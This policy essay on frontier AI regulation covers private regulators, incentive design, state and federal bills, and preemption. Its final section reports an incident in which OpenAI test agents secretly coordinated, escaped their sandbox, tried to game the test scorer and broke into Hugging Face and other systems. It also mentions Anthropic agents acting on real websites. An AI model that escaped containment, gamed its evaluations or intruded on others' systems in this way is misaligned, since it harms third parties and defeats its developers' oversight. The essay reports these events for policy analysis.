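Ball gives the commission the power to revoke a regulator's licence in order to prevent a race to the bottom. All certificates give the same legal protection, so developers would otherwise have good reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and the others would have to relax their standards to keep their clients. He imagines that Companies A and B both use Regulator C, which is known to be lenient. B's model causes a major harm, and the commission finds that C supervised B poorly and revokes C's licence. A then loses its protection too, even if it did nothing wrong. If A foresees this, it will choose a stricter regulator. Clients of the same regulator would depend on each other's conduct,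 as America's nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

### Whether a commission would carry out the threat

The threat to revoke a regulator's licence works only if developers believe the commission will carry it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lenient regulator saves each client $50 million a year, the safe harbour is worth $1 billion to each client, and each has a 5 per cent chance every year of causing a harm that exposes the regulator's negligence. Whether developers use that regulator could then depend on whether they expect revocation. If the regulator has two clients, the commission may be willing to revoke its licence. If it has five, revocation would strip the whole American frontier industry of protection at once, and the commission would probably hesitate.

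| Clients of the lenient regulator | Chance that at least one causes such a harm | Chance that the commission then revokes | Expected yearly loss to each client | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 80% | $78 million | No |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | $23 million | Yes |

A lenient regulator is therefore risky to join when it has few clients and much safer when every developer uses it. Developers could all join one together, which is what Ball wants to prevent.

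In a voluntary scheme, developers whose regulator lost its license could keep operating under ordinary tort law, as they do now, so officials should find revocation easier to impose than a shutdown. In Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version, those developers would have to find another licensed regulator, and officials might hesitate even more to revoke a license if no other regulator had room for them.

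Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market. If no regulator could have more than two of the five developers as clients, at least three regulators would be needed, and revoking one licence would affect at most two developers. But a regulator with two clients may not earn enough to build good tests. Hadfield and Clark warn that an industry of two or three companies would struggle to support competing regulators, and five is not many more. Ball expects some regulators to specialise, for instance in start-ups that sell AI agents. Specialising could keep more regulators in business, but it would give the largest developers more choice only if the specialists could also inspect frontier models.

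### What happened when bond issuers paid for their own ratings

Credit-rating agencies are the most worrying precedent. They rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and at first they sold their ratings to investors, who wanted accurate ones. American regulators began to use the ratings in the 1930s, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds with low ratings. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied one of its rules to the ratings of a few approved agencies. In the same decade, the agencies began charging the organisations that issued the bonds. An issuer now needed a good rating to reach many buyers, and it was paying the agency that decided its rating.

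Clark and Hadfield describe how credit rating agencies gave Enron high ratings right up to its bankruptcy in 2001, and in 2008 downgraded whole classes of mortgage investments from the top grade to junk almost overnight. The SEC had shielded the agencies it approved from lawsuits by people who relied on their ratings, and a 2006 law forbade it to regulate their methods. Officials also couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because so many financial rules depended on its ratings.

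Competition among credit rating agencies didn't solve the problem. There were ten approved agencies when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but two dominated the market. Clark and Hadfield cite research finding that after errors damaged the reputation of one of the two, Standard & Poor's, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

Ball's certificates would have some of the same faults as credit ratings. The developer would choose its own examiner, and the law would make a favourable result valuable. His commission would have more power than the SEC had, since it could investigate a regulator's work and revoke its licence. But it would have less evidence, because a lax AI regulator might go years without a disaster among its clients, whereas borrowers default often enough to give each rating agency a track record.

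The commission would also need enough money. America's aviation regulator let Boeing choose employees to certify the company's planes, and was supposed to supervise them. Clark and Hadfield report that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work for the regulator, but reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes later crashed. Ball argues that Congress might underfund a government AI regulator, and points out that the agency that controls AI chip exports lacks money despite support from both parties. He expects donors to fund private regulators, but his commission would still depend on Congress for money.

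Medical devices are a more encouraging example. Since 2017, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have accepted a single private audit of a manufacturer, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 to 2,711 in under two years. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well the scheme worked, but they liked that an auditor who won over one government would still have to satisfy the others. The scheme also had 14 auditing organisations, which thousands of manufacturers can support far more easily than five AI developers could.

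### How to pay a regulator for disasters that don't happen

If developers' money encourages leniency, the government could pay regulators to be strict. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing this. In the model, AI companies race to bring a product to market, and those that skip safety work go faster but risk a disaster. Each private regulator decides whether to spend money on detecting unsafe behaviour, and the companies see its decision before choosing how careful to be.

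The obvious way to pay regulators is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. The alternative is what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, where the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. In their main example, good detection costs the regulator 1 unit and the government's payment is 1.2 units. A regulator that doesn't invest in good detection catches no unsafe companies. The table shows what regulators earn if companies are careful only when their regulator has good detection.

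| Payment | Regulator invests in detection | Regulator doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good detection deters companies from behaving unsafely. The regulator then has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs, however large the bounty is. With the vigilant incentive, the regulator gets 1.2 for keeping its clients safe and has 0.2 left after paying for detection. A regulator that didn't invest in detection would lose the payment when the government found what it had missed.

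Ball's revocation rule resembles the vigilant incentive, since a regulator keeps its licence unless the commission finds it negligent. But the government has to be able to discover what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would have to monitor AI companies itself, so it would still have to hire experts even with private regulators.

Bova and colleagues also compared private regulators with a government regulator that was equally good at detection. In their model, the government regulator prevented more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was so low that society would have preferred speed. Private regulators did this less because they stopped investing where they couldn't change companies' behaviour. That is an advantage for ordinary AI products. But the model also implies that excessive regulation matters much less once the harm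 to outsiders is large, so the advantage is smallest for the catastrophes that frontier safety rules try to prevent.

The model fits the frontier industry poorly because it has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, all of which have to take part. Its warning about incentives is probably more reliable than its comparison with government. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which adds users to a similar game, also finds that the outcome depends on what regulators gain from doing their job properly.

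### Ostrom's conditions for lasting self-governance

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule allowed each family to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. A local official fined families that sent too many and kept half of each fine. His share was a bounty, the kind of payment that fails in the model, but it could work in Törbel because cows are easy to count.

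Ostrom looked for conditions that long-lasting arrangements like this one had in common. One was monitoring by people who used the shared resource themselves or answered to those who did. Frontier AI only partly meets this condition. Some developers have let outsiders look at their internal data, but developers can't easily monitor each other.

Another condition was graduated sanctions, which start small and increase if someone keeps breaking the rules. Ball's design is weak here because the only penalties he specifies are losing a certificate and losing a licence. A commission that was afraid to revoke a large regulator's licence might still fine it or stop it from taking new clients for a year. These penalties would frighten developers less, but the commission would be more likely to use them.

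Ostrom also found that the state has to recognise people's right to make their own rules. A licence would provide this recognition, but the recognition might not be secure. The order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 suggests that federal officials could quickly override a private regulator's decision.

In larger systems, Ostrom found small organisations nested inside bigger ones. Ball's design fits this pattern well, because a developer's own staff would handle daily problems, a private regulator would check the developer, and the commission would check the regulator.

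But Ostrom also found that most people affected by such rules could help change them. Hospital patients have no such influence over the safeguards on a frontier model. A public commission could represent them, and if governments set the goals, as Hadfield and Clark insist they should, the commission would have definite goals to invoke on the patients' behalf.

### California's version without a safe harbour

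On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, the first American law to set up a scheme of this kind. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Under the bill (full text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page, 2026), a state agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements in an audit.

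SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and it does not give them a safe harbour if they do. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
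| What do they gain? | They meet a legal duty | A safe harbour for misuse by users | Evidence they can use in court |
| What happens if their regulator or auditor loses its status? | They need another one | They lose the safe harbour | No automatic penalty |

A good audit would save a developer much less in court than Ball's safe harbour would. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages because of its users' crimes. A complete safe harbour would save the whole amount. An audit that made the developer a fifth less likely to lose each case would save $20 million, minus the cost of the audit. A frank audit could also help the victim show that the developer knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

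But SB 813's smaller reward might give developers a better reason to choose a strict auditor. Under Ball's design, a lenient regulator's certificate protects a developer as well as a strict one's, unless the commission steps in. Under SB 813, the victim's lawyer can argue in court that the audit was superficial, so a developer that wants its audit to persuade the court will need an auditor whose work can withstand that argument.

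The law deals with only part of the problem that ruined the credit ratings. An auditor may accept payment from the developer it examines, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the auditor can still fear losing next year's contract over a harsh one.

Developers may want an audit for reasons other than lawsuits. Ball thinks a good reputation could be worth more to them than avoiding an ordinary government fine, because they want to sell their models to banks and other cautious businesses. An insurer could require an audit before offering cover. California's criteria could help settle who counts as an independent auditor under the White House Accord. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may also bring the auditors more work.

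A newcomer that plans to release a powerful model for free may face none of these pressures. It might have applied for Ball's safe harbour to avoid lawsuits that could bankrupt it, but SB 813 gives it little reason to seek an audit.

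## The case for a few enforced general rules

A law covering every developer above a certain size would also bind newcomers that sign no accord and hire no auditor. Classical liberals usually distrust such laws. Dean Ball, who designed the voluntary scheme of private regulators, mostly shares that distrust. He writes in his May 2026 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *Before Leviathan Wakes*, that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", but he defends one exception.

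### Ball's exception for catastrophic risk

Ball doesn't want new laws against algorithmic discrimination or addictive algorithms. He rejects official rules against misinformation, taxes meant to protect jobs from AI, and any pause or ban on development. He also dislikes judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms. He would repeal whole areas of existing law to make room for robots and self-driving cars.

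His exception covers catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system, such as a cyberattack on banks or power plants. He makes this exception partly because of the scale of the harm. He also sees national defence as a central purpose of the state, and he thinks companies have too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them anyway. But he thinks the most important reason may be that the state will get involved whether libertarians like it or not.

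The scale of the harm doesn't by itself justify a law, because the law might not reduce that harm. The defence argument supports state action, and Adam Smith called defence the first duty of government. But a government defends a country mostly by giving orders to armies and agencies, which are organisations in Hayek's sense. If officials see a frontier model as a weapon, they may want to direct its developer as they would a weapons contractor. The defence argument could therefore lead to commands instead of general rules.

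Ball's prediction about the state supports the case for rules. He fears that once security agencies understand what frontier models can do, they will try to keep the models from the public, and he calls a state monopoly of advanced AI "the ultimate dystopia". He thinks libertarians who deny that catastrophic risks exist can delay the state only a little, and would do better to help write a law that defines and limits its role. He wants what the economist Tyler Cowen calls "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

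The government soon gave him evidence with an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. It's less clear whether a safety statute would have prevented that order. A new statute could add to the powers officials already have, so it would limit the state only if it also stopped them from using those existing powers for the same purpose.

Ball's definition also leaves out escapes such as July's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved no human criminal misusing a model.

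### Externalities and voters

People who are less suspicious of the state can reach similar laws through a simpler argument. In 2023 Anderljung, Schuett and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to make sure developers met safety standards, because outsiders would bear much of the harm. They wanted developers to register and report to regulators, and discussed fines and licences as ways to enforce the standards. American states have since adopted reporting requirements but not licensing.

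The case also depends on who has the right to decide. Suppose a developer judges that a new model has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic, and releases it because the benefits seem larger. Even if the estimate is right, the people who might fall ill had no say in the decision, whereas a legislature at least answers to them.

American voters seem to want their representatives to act on AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 per cent of Americans and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In one exit poll from November's congressional elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*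 (2026).

These polls are weak evidence for any particular law. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. Hayek also didn't think a majority's wish was enough to justify coercion, and wanted even majorities to act through general rules. A classical liberal can therefore accept that the legislature should decide how much risk strangers must bear, and still object if it does so by giving orders to one company.

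### Regulating large developers rather than models

Any such law has to define whom it covers, and many do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), argues that training compute is the wrong thing to measure. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer before giving them. This takes computing power during use rather than during training. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly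 fell below the threshold, yet it did better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models.

Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a training run that has crashed, and the law would have to specify whether that compute counts toward the threshold. A developer could then arrange its work to stay just below the threshold. If the law instead covered models with specific dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing for them.

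Some dangers don't come from a single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might own a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weak model that knows a lot about them. Each could be fairly safe alone, but together they could be dangerous if someone combined them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if their internal procedures fail. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because its manufacturer has changed something.

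They also warn against regulating every use of AI. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a firm that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking and labour law to prevent this, and the trick would be easy to spot in such a small industry. It's a bigger problem if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that. They favour heavy investment in protecting infrastructure, because strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. Regulating large companies therefore works best while dangerous models remain expensive to build.

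### Two replies to Ball

Kristian Stout, a lawyer at the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, agrees with Ball about much of the risk but thinks Ball's remedy is wrong. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), he points out that private verifiers would need licences, access to companies' systems, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. The state would still oversee AI developers, but through new intermediaries. He also fears that this oversight would slow the spread of AI systems that defend against attacks.

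Stout would focus on the point where misuse happens. A company could watch for unusual patterns of use and check the identity of customers who want its most sensitive capabilities, as banks do when people open accounts. Mill's register of poison buyers worked on the same principle. Lawmakers would set clear, enforceable rules about specific kinds of misuse and let companies decide how to comply.

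This fits Hayek's account of law better than continuous supervision does, but it covers only some of the safety functions. An identity check can stop a criminal from buying access to a model, but not from stealing its weights. It also does nothing about an agent that leaves its test environment while its developer is the only user. Stout and Ball both support enforced rules but differ over what those rules should cover.

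*AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, an essay in the political magazine Compact, makes the more basic charge that leaving the AI industry alone may defeat classical liberals' own aims. They defend free enterprise because it makes people richer and keeps the state from becoming a tyrant. But some leaders of the AI industry expect their technology to create a permanent underclass. Many in the industry have also absorbed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker, which one company might establish by pulling far enough ahead. If they are right, a hands-off approach would help build the kind of central power that classical liberals fear.

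Ball replied that he doesn't expect a singleton. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was imposed on many people but eventually left the world better off. Compact found this well put and said the essay wasn't mainly meant as a criticism of him.

A classical liberal can answer part of the charge. Hayek accepted that a private owner can coerce people, and gave the example of someone who owns the only spring in an oasis. A liberal can oppose a company with that kind of power for the same reasons they oppose a tyrannical state. But a duty to publish test results wouldn't stop a company from gaining that power, so the charge still holds against anyone who thinks a few safety rules would deal with every danger from frontier AI.

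### What the laws and bills require

Lawmakers have made several of these ideas legal requirements. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

Two federal proposals aren't yet law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill's text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives its definitions and main duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains its emergency powers. Anthropic has privately shared its own bill with members of Congress, and the law firm Baker Botts describes that bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI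 Safety Bill* (2026).

| | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts summarises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | California and New York: 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Very large models, and either $500 million a year from AI or $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
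| Testing | California and New York: publish how the developer assesses risk, and the results | Test to the state of the art, including simulated attacks | Publish how the developer assesses risk, and the results | Test for serious risks |
| Safety plan | California and New York: publish and follow | Assess and reduce risks; keep documents for regulators | Publish and follow, with federal minimum requirements | Publish |
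| Security of weights | California and New York: describe in the plan | Adequate protection | Describe in the plan | None listed |
| Incident reports | California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours | Without undue delay | 72 hours | Report major incidents |
| Outside checks | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | The Commission can evaluate a model | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Regular review by registered evaluators |
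| Blocking a model | California and New York: no special power | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Court order, only at the Department of Commerce's request |
| Largest fine | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | None listed |

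The fines differ more than the duties do. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million. California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting a year could cost it $365 million.

Some of the gaps also matter, including one in whistleblower protection. California protects employees who report dangers, and Anthropic's draft would do the same. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

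### State law and the new Congress

The hardest political question about the FRONTIER Act has been how it should treat state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new summary that changes this to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then keep rules more protective than the federal ones, but federal rules would override weaker state rules.

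Under this version, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline, while another state could require a report within 24 hours. It won't always be so easy to tell which rule is more protective. A state might require faster reports but define an incident more narrowly, and someone would have to decide whether its rule still applied.

Classical liberals have reasons to like both state and national rules. Separate states can try different rules and learn from each other, which is close to how Hayek thought good rules spread. At an event that Keith (2026) covers in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". But a developer usually sells the same model in every state. If one state requires an expensive test, the developer may have to run it for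 the whole country, so the strictest state sets the rule for people who can't vote there. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued at the same event for one national approach and said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

The July version also carried a legal risk. Courts might decide that compulsory safety reports violate developers' freedom of speech. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that nothing in the bill tied the ban on state rules to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the ban could survive and leave no rules in those areas. A federal floor would largely avoid this, since the state laws would remain in force.

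The bill hasn't left committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. According to the roundup's summary of that report, the new version would widen incident reporting. It would also add disclosures and audits to cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work.

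Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they need President Trump's consent. His administration has opposed even a modest bill from his own party. In February it wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill in Utah, which used the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds, and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

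The new Congress will also consider much stronger measures than Ball's narrow exception. One of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

### Whether a threshold can be general

A threshold that covers five or ten companies can still count as a general rule, even though it looks a lot like a list of names, because it also applies to any company that grows to the same size. The compute threshold should cover more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years.

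By then the threshold may cover models that nobody considers dangerous. Officials could raise it, but if they know how much each company spends, they can choose a number that exempts a company they favour. The FRONTIER Act limits this power in ways Hayek would probably have liked. The responsible official must publish the reasons for a change, wait at least 180 days, and apply the new threshold only to later obligations. Although these limits stop the official from lowering the threshold to target a particular company, the official could still raise it to exempt one.

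The dollar thresholds need a separate defence, since revenue doesn't make a model dangerous. Exempting small companies makes sense if the paperwork would ruin them, but California's $500 million revenue test also exempts rich companies that sell very little. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model but had no customers yet would escape California's heaviest duties. It would also escape those of the FRONTIER Act, because the higher tiers require both spending and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it, and so would the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, which require only one or the other. A law meant to protect the public should apply to companies according to the danger they pose, and spending is a better guide to that danger than revenue.

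Hayek also asked whether people inside and outside the class both favour the distinction, and here they seem to. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would bind the company, and polls suggest that the public wants more regulation. Small developers have less to fear from these laws than they had from the licensing that OpenAI supported in 2023, since the heaviest duties don't apply to them. The large developers may have mixed motives, though, because a company can support a mild law to avoid a harsher one.

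The FRONTIER Act's top tier is the most doubtful case of a general rule. It covers developers that in three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Hayek trusted general rules partly because legislators don't know whom a rule will affect, but this bill's sponsors could probably name every company that qualifies. The rule can still be general in form, but it needs courts and published reasons to be fair in practice.

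These bills do worse on another of Hayek's tests, that a rule should bind the government too. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities in commerce, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A government agency that trained a frontier model could therefore create the same danger as a private developer without having the same duties. A military laboratory's need for secrecy might justify different reporting rules, but not weaker containment.

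### Publishing, reporting and blocking

A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident comes fairly close to a general rule, because every covered developer knows of it in advance and can comply without asking permission. The FRONTIER Act also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current statement on file. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, location and contacts, and the fine for not filing it is $10,000 a day, so the requirement is less like a licence than it sounds.

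Hayek supported laws against fraud and the exploitation of ignorance, and these duties can be defended on the same grounds, because people who can't see inside a company are easy to mislead about its safety. This defence is better than calling the duties rules of just conduct, which strictly they aren't, because a report to a government office serves that office's work.

A duty to publish safety plans can also expand beyond disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would set minimum requirements for safety plans and review them every year, so a duty to disclose a plan could become a duty to have the plan the official prefers. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could easily disagree about that risk by a factor of a hundred, so a developer can't know beforehand what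 the verifier will decide. This makes the duty more like case-by-case approval.

A power to block a model is even further from a general rule, because it ends in an order to one company. Such an order isn't always arbitrary. A court that stops a factory from poisoning a river names only that factory, but it applies a rule that every factory owner knew. How arbitrary an order to block a model is depends on how well the developer can predict it.

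The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must be at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. But the bill requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk of such harm and doesn't specify whether a 1 per cent chance is enough, so a developer may not be able to tell from the rule whether its next model is legal.

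The bill makes up for some of this with procedure. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Each order must state its basis and what the developer has to do to get it lifted. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. If Anthropic's account of the June letter is right, these safeguards would be a large improvement.

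Anthropic's draft would instead require the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal court in Washington before anyone could halt a model, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on the scale that the draft describes. Requiring court approval first protects developers better, but even a day's delay may be too long if a company is about to post a dangerous model's weights online. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act without notice in such an emergency.

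The two proposals also differ in how far they limit the state, which is Ball's concern. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited export control instead, as in June, might still bypass the procedure. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, but Ball's argument requires it.

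Lawmakers can also separate the general rule in a blocking power from the authority to issue orders. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. All the companies covered could meet that duty in the same way. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophes. A legislator could reasonably support the duty but want tighter limits on the Secretary's power to order a shutdown.

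### One duty written two ways

Even a duty that applies to everyone can be broad or detailed. A legislature that wanted developers to contain their agents could write either of these:

- **As a principle:** A developer must take reasonable care to keep an agent under test from acting on other people's computers.
- **As a detailed rule:** A developer must test agents only on machines with no connection to the internet, and must check this before every test.

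The detailed rule would have stopped Anthropic's model from filing visa applications on the real State Department website. It's also easy to understand, and an inspector could check compliance in minutes. But a developer following it couldn't test how an agent behaves on real websites, so customers might be the first to discover its faults. An agent could also damage another company's files on a shared private network even if its developer obeyed the rule.

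The principle covers both situations and lets engineers choose the method. Its weakness is the word "reasonable", because two developers might take the same precautions and get different verdicts from different officials. Neither would know what counted as reasonable until somebody had broken the rule. Hayek's argument about knowledge therefore favours the principle, but his demand that people know the law in advance favours the detailed rule.

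A third version, which avoids much of the conflict, would forbid a developer's agent from entering a computer without its owner's permission. This is close to the ordinary rule against trespass. Anyone can understand it, and it doesn't tell engineers how to do their work. But because it is a rule about results, officials can enforce it only after an agent has broken in. That delay is tolerable if the harm is a corrupted file, but if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the law has to require some precaution beforehand, and lawmakers again have to choose between a principle and a detailed rule.

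Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments begin with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more detailed rules as knowledge improves. The FRONTIER Act would move faster, giving officials only 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans. The EU combines broad duties in its AI Act with a code of practice that gives a detailed way of meeting them. A developer with a better method can use that instead, but must convince the Commission that it is adequate.

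## Who bears the cost when testing, containment or security fails

The first disagreement between the rival positions is over who bears the harm when a developer fails. If the developer does, it has its own reasons to be careful and a law may add little, but if the harm falls on strangers, the developer can save money by putting them at risk. The incidents of July 2026 provide good evidence on this for containment and testing, but there is less evidence for security of weights and safeguards against misuse.

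### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do, and had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked alone found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet through flaws in the company's own systems, and looked for ways to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI says this was pointless because its version of the test did not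 include the check that the agents were trying to get round.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. OpenAI also found that the agents had misused someone's account at a second company and taken over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public.

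Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, called in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached its data. It linked its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after they had attacked its research network and set off an alarm there.

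Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 26 June, agents took control of a shared service. The next day, staff traced an alert to the same kind of test and decided that they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests within days.

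OpenAI's safeguards were strongest in the products its customers used. In later experiments, running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a good reason to leave some of these safeguards out of a test of what the models could do, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can run without limiting the model. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but not these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

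OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research network after the incident, and it reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research", including a pause in some training. It gives no figure for the cost, and says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face had to pay for its own clean-up, at least at first. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to develop better defences, and for a full record of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reported that Delangue later told CNN that the talks were going well, and that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long lawsuit.

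Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in late September. The group wants a court order against further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Such an order might protect other third parties, but it wouldn't compensate Hugging Face.

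This should have been an easy case for liability, because the victim knew who had caused the damage, and the culprit had admitted it and could afford to pay. Even so, the victim preferred to negotiate. The possibility of a lawsuit may still have helped Delangue in the talks, but smaller victims would have less to bargain with.

### The organisations that Anthropic's models breached

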